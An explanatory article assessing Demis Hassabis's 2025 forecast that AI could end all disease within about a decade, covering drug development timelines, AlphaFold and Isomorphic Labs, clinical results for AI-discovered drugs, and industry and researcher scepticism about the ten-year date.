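# Demis Hassabis's 2025 prediction that AI could end all disease within a decade

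## What Hassabis said and how he has restated it

In an interview broadcast on 20 April 2025, Demis Hassabis, a British computer scientist who then ran Google's artificial intelligence laboratory, Google DeepMind, told Scott Pelley of the American CBS news programme 60 Minutes that AI might end disease within about ten years. The fourteen-minute segment, 60 Minutes' *What's next for AI at DeepMind, Google's artificial intelligence lab* (2025), dealt mostly with chatbots, robots, and the laboratory's pursuit of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with all the cognitive abilities of a human.

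Hassabis raised the prospect of curing disease while discussing drug design. He told Pelley that it takes "10 years and billions of dollars to design just one drug" and that AI could perhaps reduce that "from years to maybe months or maybe even weeks", according to CBS News' *What's next in artificial intelligence according to a tech visionary*. VentureBeat (2025) reported that he also said "one day maybe we can cure all disease with the help of AI". When Pelley asked about the end of disease, Hassabis answered, "I think that's within reach," according to Business Today's *AI could eradicate all disease in just 10 years* (2025). "Maybe within the next decade or so, I don't see why not."

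Hassabis worded this forecast loosely. He put "maybe" before the date and "or so" after it, and "I don't see why not" means that he knows of no obstacle, which is weaker than a reason to expect success. *Google DeepMind founder says AI could cure all disease by 2035* (Griffin, 2025) quotes him more fully and shows that he first gave no date ("one day maybe") and mentioned a decade only when the interviewer pressed him.

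Later accounts left out much of this. Business Today's headline read "in just 10 years", and Griffin wrote that AI "will be able to" cure all diseases in that time. In the same interview, Hassabis said AGI was five to ten years away, and a few outlets mistakenly gave that as his timeline for curing disease. CBS News reported the two forecasts separately.

Hassabis has unusual credentials on the subject and an unusual stake in it. He took top honours in computer science at Cambridge and then a doctorate in cognitive neuroscience at University College London, according to Axios' *DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis sees "watershed moment" for AI*. He co-founded DeepMind in 2010 and sold it to Google in 2014. The laboratory became famous for two results, both recorded in the short biography in *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science* (Hassabis and Manyika, 2026). In 2016 its program AlphaGo became the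 first to beat a world champion at the board game Go, and in 2020 AlphaFold 2 solved the fifty-year-old problem of predicting a protein's shape. Hassabis and his colleague John Jumper shared half of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for the protein work.

Hassabis has a stake in the forecast as chief executive of Isomorphic Labs, a drug-design company he founded inside Google's parent, Alphabet, in 2021 to build on AlphaFold. Isomorphic had raised $7.7 billion over three rounds by November 2026, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *Isomorphic Labs raises $5bn for AI drug design as first trials approach* (2026). Its investors are betting on a version of the forecast, though his stake doesn't make the forecast wrong.

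On 5 August 2026, Alphabet announced that Hassabis was stepping down as chief executive of Google DeepMind to become its chair and Alphabet's chief scientist. Koray Kavukcuoglu, until then the laboratory's chief technology officer, took over daily operations. Nolan (2026), in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*, described the move in the context of a delayed flagship model and several departures, including Jumper's to the rival company Anthropic. Hassabis told staff he would use some of the time this freed to do more at Isomorphic.

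### How a drug gets made, and which part he wants to speed up

Whether a decade is plausible depends a good deal on how the "10 years and billions of dollars" are spent, and very little of that time and money goes to design in the ordinary sense.

Work on a new drug usually starts with a target, the molecule in the body, most often a protein, that the drug is meant to act on. Chemists then look for a compound that binds to the target and changes what it does. The first compounds they find are nearly always poor drugs, because they bind weakly, the liver destroys them, or they also act on other molecules they shouldn't. The chemists make and test variants until one is good enough to prepare for tests in people. That compound is the drug candidate. The work from choosing a target to having a candidate is called drug discovery, and it commonly takes three to five years. Fortune (2026) quotes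 Isomorphic's chief scientific officer, Miles Congreve, comparing the traditional search to "Whac-a-Mole". The comparison is fair, since fixing one fault in a molecule tends to bring out another.

Next come laboratory and animal tests, for a year or so, to find out whether the candidate is poisonous and what dose might be safe to try. Then the clinical trials begin, in three phases:

- Phase 1 is mainly about safety. A few dozen people, usually healthy volunteers, take the drug at rising doses. It lasts a year or two, and roughly half of candidates get through.
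- Phase 2 looks for first signs of benefit, in perhaps a hundred to a few hundred patients, over two or three years. Most candidates fail here. Fewer than a third go on.
- Phase 3 tests for benefit in large groups, from several hundred patients to several thousand, against a placebo or the existing treatment. It takes around three years, costs more than any other stage, and somewhat more than half of the drugs pass.

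A regulator then reviews the results, which takes about another year and usually ends in approval. These are rough averages that vary a lot by disease. An antibiotic trial can produce results in weeks, while a trial of a drug meant to slow dementia has to follow people for a year and a half or more to detect an effect.

Multiplying the pass rates together shows that somewhat under one candidate in ten reaches patients. Fortune gives similar figures for the whole process: more than a decade, more than $2 billion, and a 90% failure rate in clinical trials. Cost estimates of that size normally include the money companies lose on failures, so the success rate (the share of candidates entering trials that regulators approve) affects the price of a drug at least as much as the speed of any one stage.

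The two halves of Hassabis's comparison measure different things. The ten years and billions of dollars cover the whole process from target to approval, even though he spoke of what it takes "to design" a drug. The months or weeks can only describe discovery, because a phase 3 trial alone must follow patients for longer than that. VentureBeat took the comparison at face value and wrote of timelines shrinking from a decade to weeks.

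His later remarks support the narrower reading. In September 2025 he gave a target for drug discovery alone in Bloomberg's *DeepMind CEO Sees AI Cutting Drug Discovery From Years to Months* (2025). According to a summary of a video interview, *Demis Hassabis on AI's Next Big Breakthrough, 2050 and More!* (2026), he explicitly separated discovery from clinical trials, saying that discovery would fall to months or weeks and that AI would streamline the trials.

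If Hassabis is right about discovery and AI cuts it from four years to one month, a drug that would have taken twelve years would take about eight, assuming nothing else changes. That would be a very large gain for the industry. But a drug designed in the month of the broadcast would still have a nine in ten chance of never reaching pharmacies, and if it did reach them, it would be around 2033. Ending disease by about 2035 would also require much shorter trials or candidates that are much more likely to succeed, and probably both.

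### What would count as being right

The prediction is hard to score because its wording allows several quite different outcomes.

Hassabis's phrase "with the help of AI" could mean only that AI is one tool among many. That condition would be very easy to meet, since hardly any drug company will be working without AI by 2035. The phrase could also mean that the cures exist because of AI, which would require showing that they would not have come, or would have come much later, without it. Hassabis clearly believes something close to this stronger claim, though his wording commits him only to the weaker one.

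Finding a treatment is also different from curing the people who need it. Tablets that clear hepatitis C in nearly everyone who takes them have been on sale for more than ten years, but tens of millions of people still carry the virus, mostly because nobody has diagnosed them or they can't get the drug. A chemist and a health minister could reasonably disagree about whether medicine has cured hepatitis C. Griffin otherwise accepts the forecast but similarly says that access to the cures "is a different matter".

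"All disease" is the most demanding part of the prediction. Read literally, it includes thousands of rare inherited conditions, some with too few patients for an ordinary trial, and infections that have not yet appeared. It also includes the many illnesses that doctors can now control but not cure, such as HIV and type 1 diabetes. Good treatments for most cancers, heart disease and Alzheimer's would be a major achievement but would still fall well short of ending all disease.

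Pelley asked about the end of disease, and Hassabis said it was within reach. Taken literally, his answer means that people would stop being ill. His argument in the interview, though, was about designing drugs faster. Even if everything he said about design comes true, it supports only a more modest claim, that by the mid-2030s researchers could have promising compounds for most diseases whose causes they understand. Writers covering the prediction, both for and against, have tended to pick one of these claims without saying which.

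### The wording before and since

Hassabis had used the ten-year figure before the broadcast, at The Times Tech Summit in October 2024, the month of his Nobel Prize. *Deepmind chief predicts AI could cure all diseases within a decade* reports that he said AI could be capable of curing all diseases within ten years and that AGI was "two or three big innovations" away. He told Axios that month that "we don't have to wait" for AGI to make progress on drugs, and that AI could already "revolutionize drug discovery". His position in April 2025 was therefore about the same, with the decade starting six months later.

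After that, the ten-year date is harder to find in his statements. He told Bloomberg in September 2025 that in the next couple of years he would "like to see" discovery time "cut down in a matter of months, instead of years". This goal is nearer than ending disease and much easier to check. He expressed it as a hope, but Bloomberg reported in its opening lines that the technology "will soon" do it.

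In February 2026, Hassabis gave a longer span in an interview with Fortune's editor-in-chief. He said that in "10, 15 years' time" he expected a "new golden era of discovery", in which "medicine won't look like it does today". *Google's Nobel-winning AI leader sees a 'renaissance' ahead* (Lichtenberg, 2026) includes curing diseases in this picture, but only in Lichtenberg's paraphrase, which refers to "major diseases", while the 2025 broadcast referred to all diseases. The interview therefore doesn't provide a revised date for the end of disease.

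In May 2026 Hassabis returned to the aim of ending all disease. Near the end of the keynote at Google I/O, the company's annual developer conference, he said that Google DeepMind hoped to remake drug discovery "with the goal of one day solving all disease". Song (2026), a columnist at The Verge, noted that he said it "with a completely deadpan face". The phrase "one day" sets no date, like half of what he had told Pelley, and calling the end of disease a "goal" is a weaker claim than calling it "within reach".

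The ten-year timeframe has persisted more in other people's accounts of Hassabis's views than in his own statements. Roberto Nickson interviewed him the day after the keynote, and the description of the video, *The AI Breakthrough That Will Change Everything* (Nickson, 2026), says he believes AI will help cure every disease on Earth within a decade. That wording comes from the video's makers. According to a machine-written summary of an interview on the site Summify, Hassabis reiterated the belief he stated in April 2025. The summary may be accurate, which would mean he still held to the date when he gave that interview. But it is weak evidence, because automatic summaries often attribute the premise of a host's question to the guest.

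Hassabis did not repeat the forecast in his August 2026 note to staff, which Google published in *The next chapter of our AI momentum* (Pichai and Hassabis). The note would have been a natural place for it, since he was explaining why he wanted more time for Isomorphic and wrote that AGI felt "close at hand". He wrote that AI should prove its value to the world, and that there was no better way than "to help finally cure diseases like cancer". He gave no deadline for this and did not extend the goal to all disease.

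Hassabis's latest wording is narrower still. When Isomorphic Labs announced $5 billion of new funding on 17 November 2026, he said the money would help in "driving our first therapeutic programs towards clinical trials" (Isomorphic Labs, 2026). So nineteen months after the prediction, his own company had not yet tested a drug in a person.

In the available direct quotations since April 2025, Hassabis keeps the goal of ending disease but gives deadlines only for drug discovery, where he has more control over the result. He has not withdrawn or changed his original date for ending disease.

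## What AI has done for drug design so far

Hassabis's confidence about drug discovery comes from AlphaFold. He had wanted to apply AI to drugs for years but was waiting for a sign that the methods were strong enough. He said in *Nobel Prize winner Demis Hassabis talks about his vision for Isomorphic*, a 2023 interview that Endpoints News republished after the prize, that AlphaFold 2 was "the moment for me to press go".

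### What AlphaFold does

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, which largely determines what the protein can do. AlphaFold 2 takes the chain's sequence, written as a string of letters, and predicts the three-dimensional positions of the protein's atoms.

To predict a protein's shape, AlphaFold first looks up related proteins in other organisms. If two positions far apart on the protein chain tend to mutate together, they probably touch in the folded protein, because a change in one has to fit a change in the other. AlphaFold combines these clues with patterns it learned from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive where biologists have deposited laboratory-measured structures since 1971. The archive held about 170,000 structures when DeepMind trained AlphaFold 2.

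AlphaFold gives each amino acid in a predicted structure a confidence score from 0 to 100. Above 90, the fine detail is usually right. Between 70 and 90, the general path of the chain is usually right. Below 50, the predicted structure means very little, often because that stretch of the protein has no fixed shape. A separate score estimates how far one part of the protein may be misplaced relative to another, since AlphaFold can predict the shape of each part correctly without reliably predicting how they fit together. When DeepMind released its predictions for human proteins in 2021, 58% of the amino acids scored above 70. Even a high score isn't enough for a drug designer, because proteins move and AlphaFold 2 predicts a single shape with no drug bound to it.

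Hassabis has described AlphaFold's output as "a billion years of PhD time". The figure comes from multiplying 200 million predicted structures by about five years of a doctoral student's work each. Five years is reasonable for a difficult protein. A former neuroscience student, writing in the AI publication Transformer, recalls that isolating a handful of proteins for imaging can take up most of a student's twenties.

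The trouble is the 200 million. Humans have roughly 20,000 genes that code for proteins, so at five years each the human share comes to about 100,000 years. Most of the rest are proteins from bacteria, plants and other organisms, many of them near copies of one another, and nobody would have spent five years on each. Older software could already model a protein reasonably well if a close relative was in the archive. The figure also treats a prediction as equal to a measurement, which it isn't where confidence is low. The multiplication is correct, then, but most of the billion years is work that no one would have done. (A hundred thousand years is still a lot of PhDs.)

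### From a shape to a drug

Hassabis doesn't claim that AlphaFold designs drugs. He said in Fortune's *How Demis Hassabis is leading Google through an innovator's dilemma* (2026) that knowing a protein's structure is "only one small part of that whole process".

A chemist also needs to know where on the protein a compound will bind and how tightly. The compound then has to get from the gut to the right tissue without turning into something poisonous.

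Hassabis told Dunn in the 2023 interview that Isomorphic needed "another half-dozen big breakthroughs" on the scale of AlphaFold to do all of this. He expected new versions of AlphaFold to help with binding, but said that absorption and what later happens to the compound in the body would need "completely new technologies".

In late 2025, researchers at the Swiss drug company Novartis used generative AI to design 15 million possible compounds against a protein involved in Huntington's disease, according to The Next Web's *AI can screen 15 million molecules in a day* (2026). They made about 60 of them in the laboratory and found one promising chemical skeleton to develop further. This saved an enormous amount of laboratory work, but the skeleton was still some way short of a drug candidate.

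Isomorphic Labs has made the most progress in predicting how molecules bind. AlphaFold 3, which it developed with Google DeepMind and unveiled in 2024, predicts how proteins fit together with small molecules, DNA and RNA. In February 2026 the company published a technical report on a successor, the Isomorphic Labs Drug Design Engine (IsoDDE). According to MoveTheNeedle.news, in the hardest test, which used molecular structures unlike any in the training data, IsoDDE placed the small molecule correctly about half the time, compared with about a quarter for AlphaFold 3, and the gap was smaller on more familiar structures. Isomorphic also reports that IsoDDE estimates binding strength more accurately than the best physics-based simulations, at a fraction of the time and cost, and finds previously unknown binding pockets.

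Mohammed AlQuraishi, a computational biologist at Columbia University who is building open versions of AlphaFold, compared the advance to "an AlphaFold4" in *An AlphaFold 4*, a reposted article on the release. He added that "we know nothing of the details". Isomorphic is keeping the model private, Scientific American reported, so other laboratories can't rerun the tests or build on the method. AlphaFold 2, by contrast, was free for anyone to use and check.

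According to Clinical Laboratory International, the report covers four binding tasks: predicting how small molecules sit on proteins, how antibodies bind to their targets, how strong the binding is, and where the usable pockets are. Isomorphic calls these a subset of what the engine can do, but outsiders cannot tell how far it has got with absorption and toxicity. Judging by the published results, Isomorphic has made good progress on perhaps half of the list Hassabis gave in 2023.

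### Isomorphic's money and its trial dates

Investors have put $7.7 billion into Isomorphic, in rounds of $600 million in March 2025, $2.1 billion in May 2026 and $5 billion in November 2026. The company did not disclose its valuation in the last round, though Bloomberg had earlier reported a figure of about $50 billion, according to Dina (2026), in *Isomorphic Labs raises $5bn in a round led by Sequoia and Greenoaks*.

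Drug companies have committed much less cash. According to a blog post by Dubach, Eli Lilly paid Isomorphic $45 million upfront in 2024 and Novartis paid $37.5 million, with a further $1.7 billion and $1.2 billion due if the work reaches agreed milestones. The companies therefore lose little if the drugs fail. Novartis expanded its deal a year later, which suggests that its chemists were pleased with the work, and Johnson & Johnson signed a deal with Isomorphic in January 2026.

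Hassabis counted 17 active drug programmes in early 2026 and more than 20 by November. His ambitions grew faster, from "dozens of drugs each year" in January (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Inside Big Pharma and VC's big bet on AI*) to "hundreds of drugs a year", the aim he gave Bloomberg in November. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves about fifty new drugs a year from the entire industry.

Isomorphic Labs has delayed its first human trial. In early 2025 Hassabis said that it would have AI-designed drugs in trials by the end of that year. In July its then president, Colin Murdoch, told Fortune (2025) that "we haven't got that yet, but we're making good progress". No trial had started by the end of the year, and at Davos in January 2026 Hassabis moved the date to the end of 2026, as Reuters' *Google-backed Isomorphic Labs delays clinical trial timeline* (2026) reported. By April Murdoch's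 successor, Max Jaderberg, was saying that trials were close but gave no date, according to Mugglehead.

In November Hassabis declined to give Bloomberg an updated target. He said regulatory submissions were on track and there would be more to announce in 2027. According to a summary in Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), MIT Technology Review reported on 4 December 2026 that Isomorphic had not yet begun any human trial. The company has missed its first date and, with less than four weeks left in the year, looks very likely to miss the second.

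Delays of a year or two are ordinary in this industry, and Hassabis's older forecast could still come true. In 2023 he told Dunn that success in three to five years would mean having candidates in trials, which gives him until 2028. But Isomorphic is five years old, and a conventional company starting in 2021 could expect to reach a first trial at about the same time. Isomorphic spent much of that period building its models, so later programmes may well go faster, but it has not yet produced an example of discovery taking only months.

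Other companies have come closer, using AI to cut the time needed to produce a drug candidate from three or four years to as little as 13 to 18 months, according to The Next Web. The gain is real, but even 13 months is far longer than the "maybe even weeks" that Hassabis mentioned to Pelley.

### How the drugs have done in people

By January 2024, at least 75 drugs and vaccines from companies built around AI had entered clinical trials, according to Boston Consulting Group. Two of the most advanced are rentosertib and zasocitinib, and the case for AI is rather different in each.

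Rentosertib is Insilico Medicine's treatment for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs and usually kills within a few years. Insilico used one AI system to choose the target, an enzyme called TNIK, and another to generate the molecule. In its phase 2a trial, which Nature Medicine published in June 2025, doctors in China randomly assigned 71 patients to a placebo or one of three dosing schedules for twelve weeks. The amount of air patients could force out of their lungs in one breath rose by an average of 98 millilitres among the 18 who took 60 milligrams once a day, and fell by an average of 20 millilitres among the 17 on placebo.

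Existing drugs for the disease only slow the decline, so a true improvement would be remarkable. But the trial was mainly a safety test, and the groups were tiny. The 95% confidence interval ran from a gain of 11 millilitres to a gain of 186 for the 60-milligram group, and from a loss of 116 to a gain of 76 for placebo. These intervals overlap, and a handful of patients could have produced the difference. The result justifies a larger and longer trial, but it is not yet good evidence that the drug works.

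Zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill, has much stronger evidence behind it but a weaker link to AI. The biotech company Nimbus discovered it with software from Schrödinger, a firm best known for simulating the physics of how molecules bind. The Japanese company Takeda bought the drug for $4 billion upfront. In December 2025 Takeda announced that it had worked better than placebo in two phase 3 trials. After sixteen weeks, more than half of the patients taking it had skin at least 90% clearer, and about three in ten had completely clear skin. Takeda said it would apply for approval in the United States and elsewhere. At the usual pace of review, a decision would come in late 2026 or 2027.

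Zasocitinib is a good example of what better design can achieve when the biology is well understood. It acts on TYK2, a protein that researchers already knew mattered in psoriasis and that an approved pill targeted. Computation helped Nimbus find a more selective molecule.

There have been failures too. *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?* (Bilodeau, 2026) reports that Verge Genomics used AI to identify a treatment for the nerve disease ALS, but the drug got no further than an early trial. Recursion, one of the best-known AI drug companies, shelved three of its drugs in May 2025. Fortune's *The AI drug breakthrough is taking a long time to arrive* (2025) described this as cost-cutting after a merger, but Recursion also dropped one of the three, for a disorder of blood vessels in the brain, because longer follow-up did not confirm earlier hints of benefit.

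Individual drugs are weak evidence of whether AI improves the odds overall. *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (Jayatunga et al., 2024), the usual reference on this question, counted the trials that AI-focused biotech companies had completed. In phase 1, 21 of 24 drugs (88%) succeeded, compared with roughly half across the industry. In phase 2, 4 of 10 succeeded, a little above the industry's rate of just under a third, but with only ten drugs the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 12% to 74%. There were too few phase 3 results to calculate a rate.

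Bilodeau's July 2026 survey describes the same pattern, with an advantage in phase 1 that might not last into later phases. This is roughly what we would expect if AI were producing better molecules. Designers can reduce many of the safety problems that make drugs fail in phase 1, but even a perfectly designed molecule will fail in phase 2 if its target was wrong.

No regulator had approved an AI-designed drug as of November 2026, according to Bloomberg's report on Isomorphic's funding. How much this means depends on what counts as AI-designed, and there is no agreed definition. *Beyond Legacy Tools* (Buvailo, 2025) found that at the start of 2025 the industry still lacked a robust definition even of an AI drug discovery company.

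A strict definition of an AI drug would require AI to have chosen the target and generated the molecule, as it did for rentosertib. A looser one would include zasocitinib, in which case the first approval may be close. An even looser one would include existing drugs that AI matched to a new disease, and by that definition AI has arguably succeeded already. In early 2020, BenevolentAI used its software to identify baricitinib, an arthritis drug, as a possible treatment for Covid-19. The FDA approved it for that use in 2022, although chemists had designed the drug years earlier by ordinary means.

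The label "AI-designed" will get harder to apply. Pfizer's chief scientific officer, Chris Boshoff, says the company already uses AI "for everything", including drafting documents and summarising safety reports. If a drug counts as AI-designed whenever AI helped at some stage, nearly every new drug will soon qualify, and the first approval of one will be weak evidence for or against Hassabis's forecast.

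### Was protein folding a special case?

An article in Transformer argues that AlphaFold succeeded so well because DeepMind chose one of the most tractable problems in biology. The Protein Data Bank provided a huge set of clean, standardised examples. The desired output was always a three-dimensional shape, and biologists already had the tools to check whether a prediction was right. Cancer has none of these advantages. In the article's words, "There is no Cancer Data Bank", and a useful answer might be anything from a pill to a living cell. Old laboratory records don't make up for the lack of data, because scientists kept them in incompatible forms and often didn't write down things that turned out to matter.

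Hassabis told Dunn that some drug companies regarded AlphaFold as a useful one-off, and that he disagreed. IsoDDE now gives him some evidence, since it extends the approach from the shape of a protein to the way a drug binds to it. But binding is the problem most like folding, and the same archive contains thousands of measured examples of it. IsoDDE also still gets about half of the least familiar cases wrong, which fits the argument that these systems are strongest where the data already exist.

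The better reply is that people can collect the missing data. Jory Bell, who invests in biotech at Playground Global, told Transformer that he now favours companies with a new way of building a dataset where none exists. Automated laboratories could plausibly collect data on absorption and many kinds of toxicity, because the experiments are similar to one another. Collecting data on how a disease progresses in a living person would be far harder. The lack of data is therefore a weaker objection to Hassabis's claim about designing drugs than to his claim about ending disease.

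### What the drug companies say

David Ricks, the chief executive of Eli Lilly, said on a podcast in early 2026 that general AI models are "not particularly good" at questions in biology or chemistry because their makers train them on human language. He said machines can predict a protein's structure well, but called that "one maybe 1,000th" of the problems in drug discovery. *Tech giants see a cure for cancer in AI* (Angelo, 2026) quotes his remarks.

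Ricks was sceptical about chatbots, and headlines presented him as a sceptic in general, but he also said the future lay in building more and more narrow prediction models, by which he meant systems like AlphaFold. That is close to Isomorphic's business plan. Ricks and Hassabis mostly agree about the method, but Hassabis says it will take half a dozen AlphaFolds, while Ricks implies something nearer a thousand. Lilly is one of Isomorphic's partners, and in January 2026 it announced a joint laboratory with the chipmaker Nvidia, in which the two would invest up to $1 billion over five years.

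His view that general models are no good at biology may also be going out of date. In September 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced that its general-purpose model, Claude, had found a molecular machine that may offer a new way to edit genes (Mion, 2026, *Anthropic CEO says AI could cure most major diseases within next decade*). That is a discovery in basic biology and a long way from a medicine, but it counts against that view.

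Jeff Leiden, executive chairman of Vertex Pharmaceuticals, called the talk of curing most diseases within a decade "complete BS", according to Shrivastav in *AI To End Cancer, Alzheimer's & Heart Disease?*. He said Vertex gave about 50 AI companies a set of 10,000 compounds to analyse, and none of them independently produced a viable drug. The remarks first appeared in The Wall Street Journal, according to *龙头药企高管集体为“AI治愈疾病”叙事降温* (2026), from the Chinese financial site 东方财富网. Leiden was answering Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, but the criticism also applies to Hassabis's similar forecast.

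The accounts of the test leave out nearly everything needed to judge its fifty failures out of fifty, including the dates, the companies, and exactly what Vertex asked for. A test from 2019 would be weak evidence about the models of 2026. Conventional chemists also fail most of the time, and there was apparently no comparison group. Vertex hasn't given up on the technology and has advertised for a senior scientist to bring AI agents into its drug discovery. Its chief scientific officer, David Altshuler, takes a milder view than Leiden. He said in BioCentury's *Beating the odds by sticking to the serial strategy* that making a medicine means getting "500 things" right, and that AI can help with several of them but not with others.

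Leiden makes a stronger argument in *Vertex's executive chairman* (2026), an essay that hardly discusses AI. When he joined Vertex in 2009, the company had spent two decades on 20 programmes that yielded one breakthrough product, which a competitor soon made obsolete. When he and his colleagues looked into why drugs fail so often, they found that scientists had usually made a compound that hit its target, but "they had chosen the wrong target in the first place". Vertex then restricted itself to diseases where genetics or existing drugs had already shown that the target mattered. According to the essay's headline, its success rate in trials is over 70%, against 10% to 20% for the industry.

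Vertex chose those diseases because the odds were good, so a company trying to cure everything couldn't expect the same rate. But if Leiden is right about why most drugs fail, a machine that designs a perfect molecule for any target in a week would not address the main cause of failure.

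## Why biomedical researchers doubt the ten-year date

Leiden's complaint about wrong targets is part of a wider objection that researchers only partly understand what drives most of the illnesses that kill people in rich countries. They need to know what drives a disease to choose a good target for it.

### Unknown biology

A few diseases have a single molecular cause. Cystic fibrosis and sickle cell anaemia each result from faults in one gene, and doctors now have very effective treatments for both. Cancer, heart disease and Alzheimer's are much more complicated. An August 2026 article in Transformer, written mainly in response to Amodei, notes that "cancer" covers more than 200 diseases and that even a single tumour affects other parts of the body. Before its cells spread, they release proteins into the blood that prepare other organs for their arrival. Even if AlphaFold predicted the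 shape of every one of those proteins, researchers would still not know why they have this effect or how to stop it.

More computing power wouldn't fill this gap by itself, because much of the necessary information doesn't exist yet. When a tumour stops responding to a drug, a doctor can take a biopsy, but measuring the contents of a cell kills it, so the sample shows only one moment in the life of a few cells. Researchers can watch cells evolve in a dish, but this reproduces little of what happens in a living body. Biologists also have no equations for a person comparable to the ones meteorologists use for the atmosphere. Old records don't fill the gap either, and the medicinal chemist Derek Lowe, whom Transformer quotes, isn't sure that anyone can clean them up.

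Dattani and Trefethen, who present the medical podcast *Hard Drugs*, opened a 2025 episode with Hassabis's words to Pelley and asked whether he was right. Dattani quoted a blog post by Claus Wilke, a computational biologist, who wrote that "we still can't predict much of anything in biology". Wilke remembers papers that made protein docking seem solved by 2003 and enzyme design by 2008. Both are still active fields, and a biologist studying a particular protein may find that no method works well on it. Researchers had started with the problems they were most likely to solve, so their successes looked more general than they were. AlphaFold has already been useful to far more biologists than those earlier programs, but this history is still a good reason for caution about any claim that a whole class of problems is solved.

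Dattani also gave the best reply to this objection, which is that people have often found drugs without understanding the disease. In 1796 Edward Jenner based a smallpox vaccine on the observation that dairymaids who had caught cowpox didn't get smallpox, about a century before anyone discovered viruses. The Chinese scientist Tu Youyou searched more than 2,000 traditional recipes for a malaria treatment, tested dozens of them and isolated artemisinin. In the 1990s, researchers testing the drug xanomeline on Alzheimer's patients found that it did little for their mental decline but reduced their hallucinations. It also made people vomit. Years later, others paired it with a second drug that blocks its effects outside the brain, and in 2024 the FDA approved the combination for schizophrenia.

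AI could plausibly be very good at noticing things like this in case reports and medical records that no human has time to read. Trefethen was especially hopeful about finding new uses for old drugs, since manufacturers already know how to make them cheaply. Dattani worried that if few people take a drug and few of those have a given disease, there may be too little data to detect a benefit.

Researchers can develop cures before biologists understand everything, but the less they know about why a drug should work, the more they depend on testing it in people.

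### The timetable for trials

Hassabis's decade ends in April 2035. Trials and regulatory review together take about seven to nine years, not counting the gaps between phases. If they took seven and a half years, near the fast end, a drug would have to enter its first trial by about October 2027 to reach patients in time. The animal tests before that take roughly a year, so chemists would have needed to finish designing the drug by about October 2026, which has already passed.

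Hassabis told Bloomberg that drug discovery might become even faster than a few months. On this timetable, however, even a drug discovered instantly today would come too late, so nearly every drug that could help fulfil the forecast would already have to exist.

The number of drugs needed is also a problem. Suppose that ending disease took 1,000 new treatments, which is probably low, since there are thousands of rare diseases alone. Teslo writes in *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* that about one candidate in ten succeeds, so 1,000 treatments would require 10,000 candidates. At that success rate, the FDA's fifty or so approvals a year imply that roughly 500 candidates enter trials each year. At that pace, 10,000 candidates would take twenty years to enter trials, but all of them would have to start within the next ten months. If half of all candidates succeeded, the 2,000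 needed would take four years to enter trials. Even if every candidate succeeded, the 1,000 needed would take two years.

These inputs are rough, and a single treatment might cover many diseases, as a good gene-editing method could do for inherited disorders. The length of trials matters more than the exact number of treatments. If trials and review together took two years, drugs could enter trials as late as April 2033, and their designers could use another five and a half years of improvements in AI.

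In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Amodei speculated that as AI got better at designing drugs, trials would speed up and might take one year. Teslo, a geneticist who co-founded a project to make trials faster and more numerous, wrote her 2026 essay in reply to Amodei. Her argument applies equally to Hassabis, who also expects AI to streamline trials.

She says Amodei confused a drug's chance of success with the time needed to prove it. Recruiting a thousand patients across ten hospitals takes time no matter how good the drug is. The patients then have to take the drug long enough for benefits and side effects to appear.

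Osteoporosis, which weakens the bones of many women after menopause, shows why better predictions may not be enough to speed up drug development. Rats lose bone in a very similar way when researchers remove their ovaries, and their responses to drugs predict human responses so well that 83.7% of phase 3 osteoporosis trials succeed, compared with 57.8% across all diseases. Hassabis wants most drugs that reach the last stage to work, as they already do for osteoporosis. Yet only two osteoporosis drugs remain in late-stage development. To win approval, a company has to show that its drug prevents fractures, which are uncommon even among people at high risk. The trials therefore enrol 10,000 to 16,000 people, follow them for three to five years and cost $500 million to $1 billion.

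Part of this objection has a good answer, because a drug with a larger effect needs a smaller or shorter trial. In a trial that counts fractures, the number of fractures needed is roughly 31 divided by the square of the natural logarithm of the ratio between the two groups' fracture rates. (This assumes the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect.) If the drug prevents 30% of fractures, the ratio is 0.7, and researchers have to wait for nearly 250 fractures. If it prevents 70%, they need just over 20. A drug that effective could therefore be tested much faster, though Teslo treats a drug's quality and the speed of its trial as almost independent.

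Larry Ellison, the executive chairman of Oracle, has said that AI could lead to a cancer vaccine devised in 48 hours, according to Fortune. Moderna designed its Covid-19 vaccine in about two days in January 2020, but the FDA didn't authorise it for emergency use until eleven months later. The final trial had 30,000 volunteers but needed only about 200 infections, which came quickly during the pandemic. Only 11 were in vaccinated people. Governments also paid for factories before the results were in, and companies overlapped stages they would normally have run one after another.

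Imatinib, a leukaemia pill, is a better guide to ordinary medicine. Researchers had known for years which faulty enzyme drove the disease, and the drug blocked it. Its first trial began in June 1998, and the FDA approved it in May 2001. At that pace, a drug could enter trials in the spring of 2032 and still meet Hassabis's date. (Most patients have to keep taking imatinib, though, so it controls the disease more often than it cures it.)

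Safety limits how far trials can shrink. If 3,000 people take a drug and none has a particular reaction, the true rate could still be as high as one in 1,000. A trial of forty people can show that a drug works very well but reveal almost nothing about a rare fatal side effect. Regulators may accept that risk in a drug for a deadly cancer, but they are unlikely to accept it in a pill that healthy people would take for decades.

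Choosing better targets, as Vertex has done, would also help, because companies would spend less money and enroll fewer patients in testing drugs that fail. But it wouldn't by itself shorten the trial of a drug that works.

The third reply is that governments can change the rules. In his essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which Transformer quotes, Amodei predicted that AI would soon produce treatments that "work really well out of the blue", and asked regulators not to be excessively sceptical of them. Teslo also wants reform, but mainly so that researchers can run many more small, early trials, because AI models now learn mostly from data on animals and cells in dishes and won't predict human results well until they have much more human data. In Australia, most early trials can start once an ethics committee has approved them and the sponsor has notified the regulator. People in the industry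 told her that this gets drugs to the first patients about twice as fast as in the United States.

Both of them also want more surrogate endpoints, which are measurements that predict a benefit before patients can feel it. For osteoporosis, the obvious one is bone density. Qualifying it for use in trials took twelve years, which Teslo blames on scattered data, weak funding and a slow, opaque process rather than on the science. AI could help find such measurements, but regulators have good reasons to check them carefully. In the 1980s, doctors gave heart attack survivors drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, reasonably assuming this would save lives. A large trial later showed that two of the drugs were killing people.

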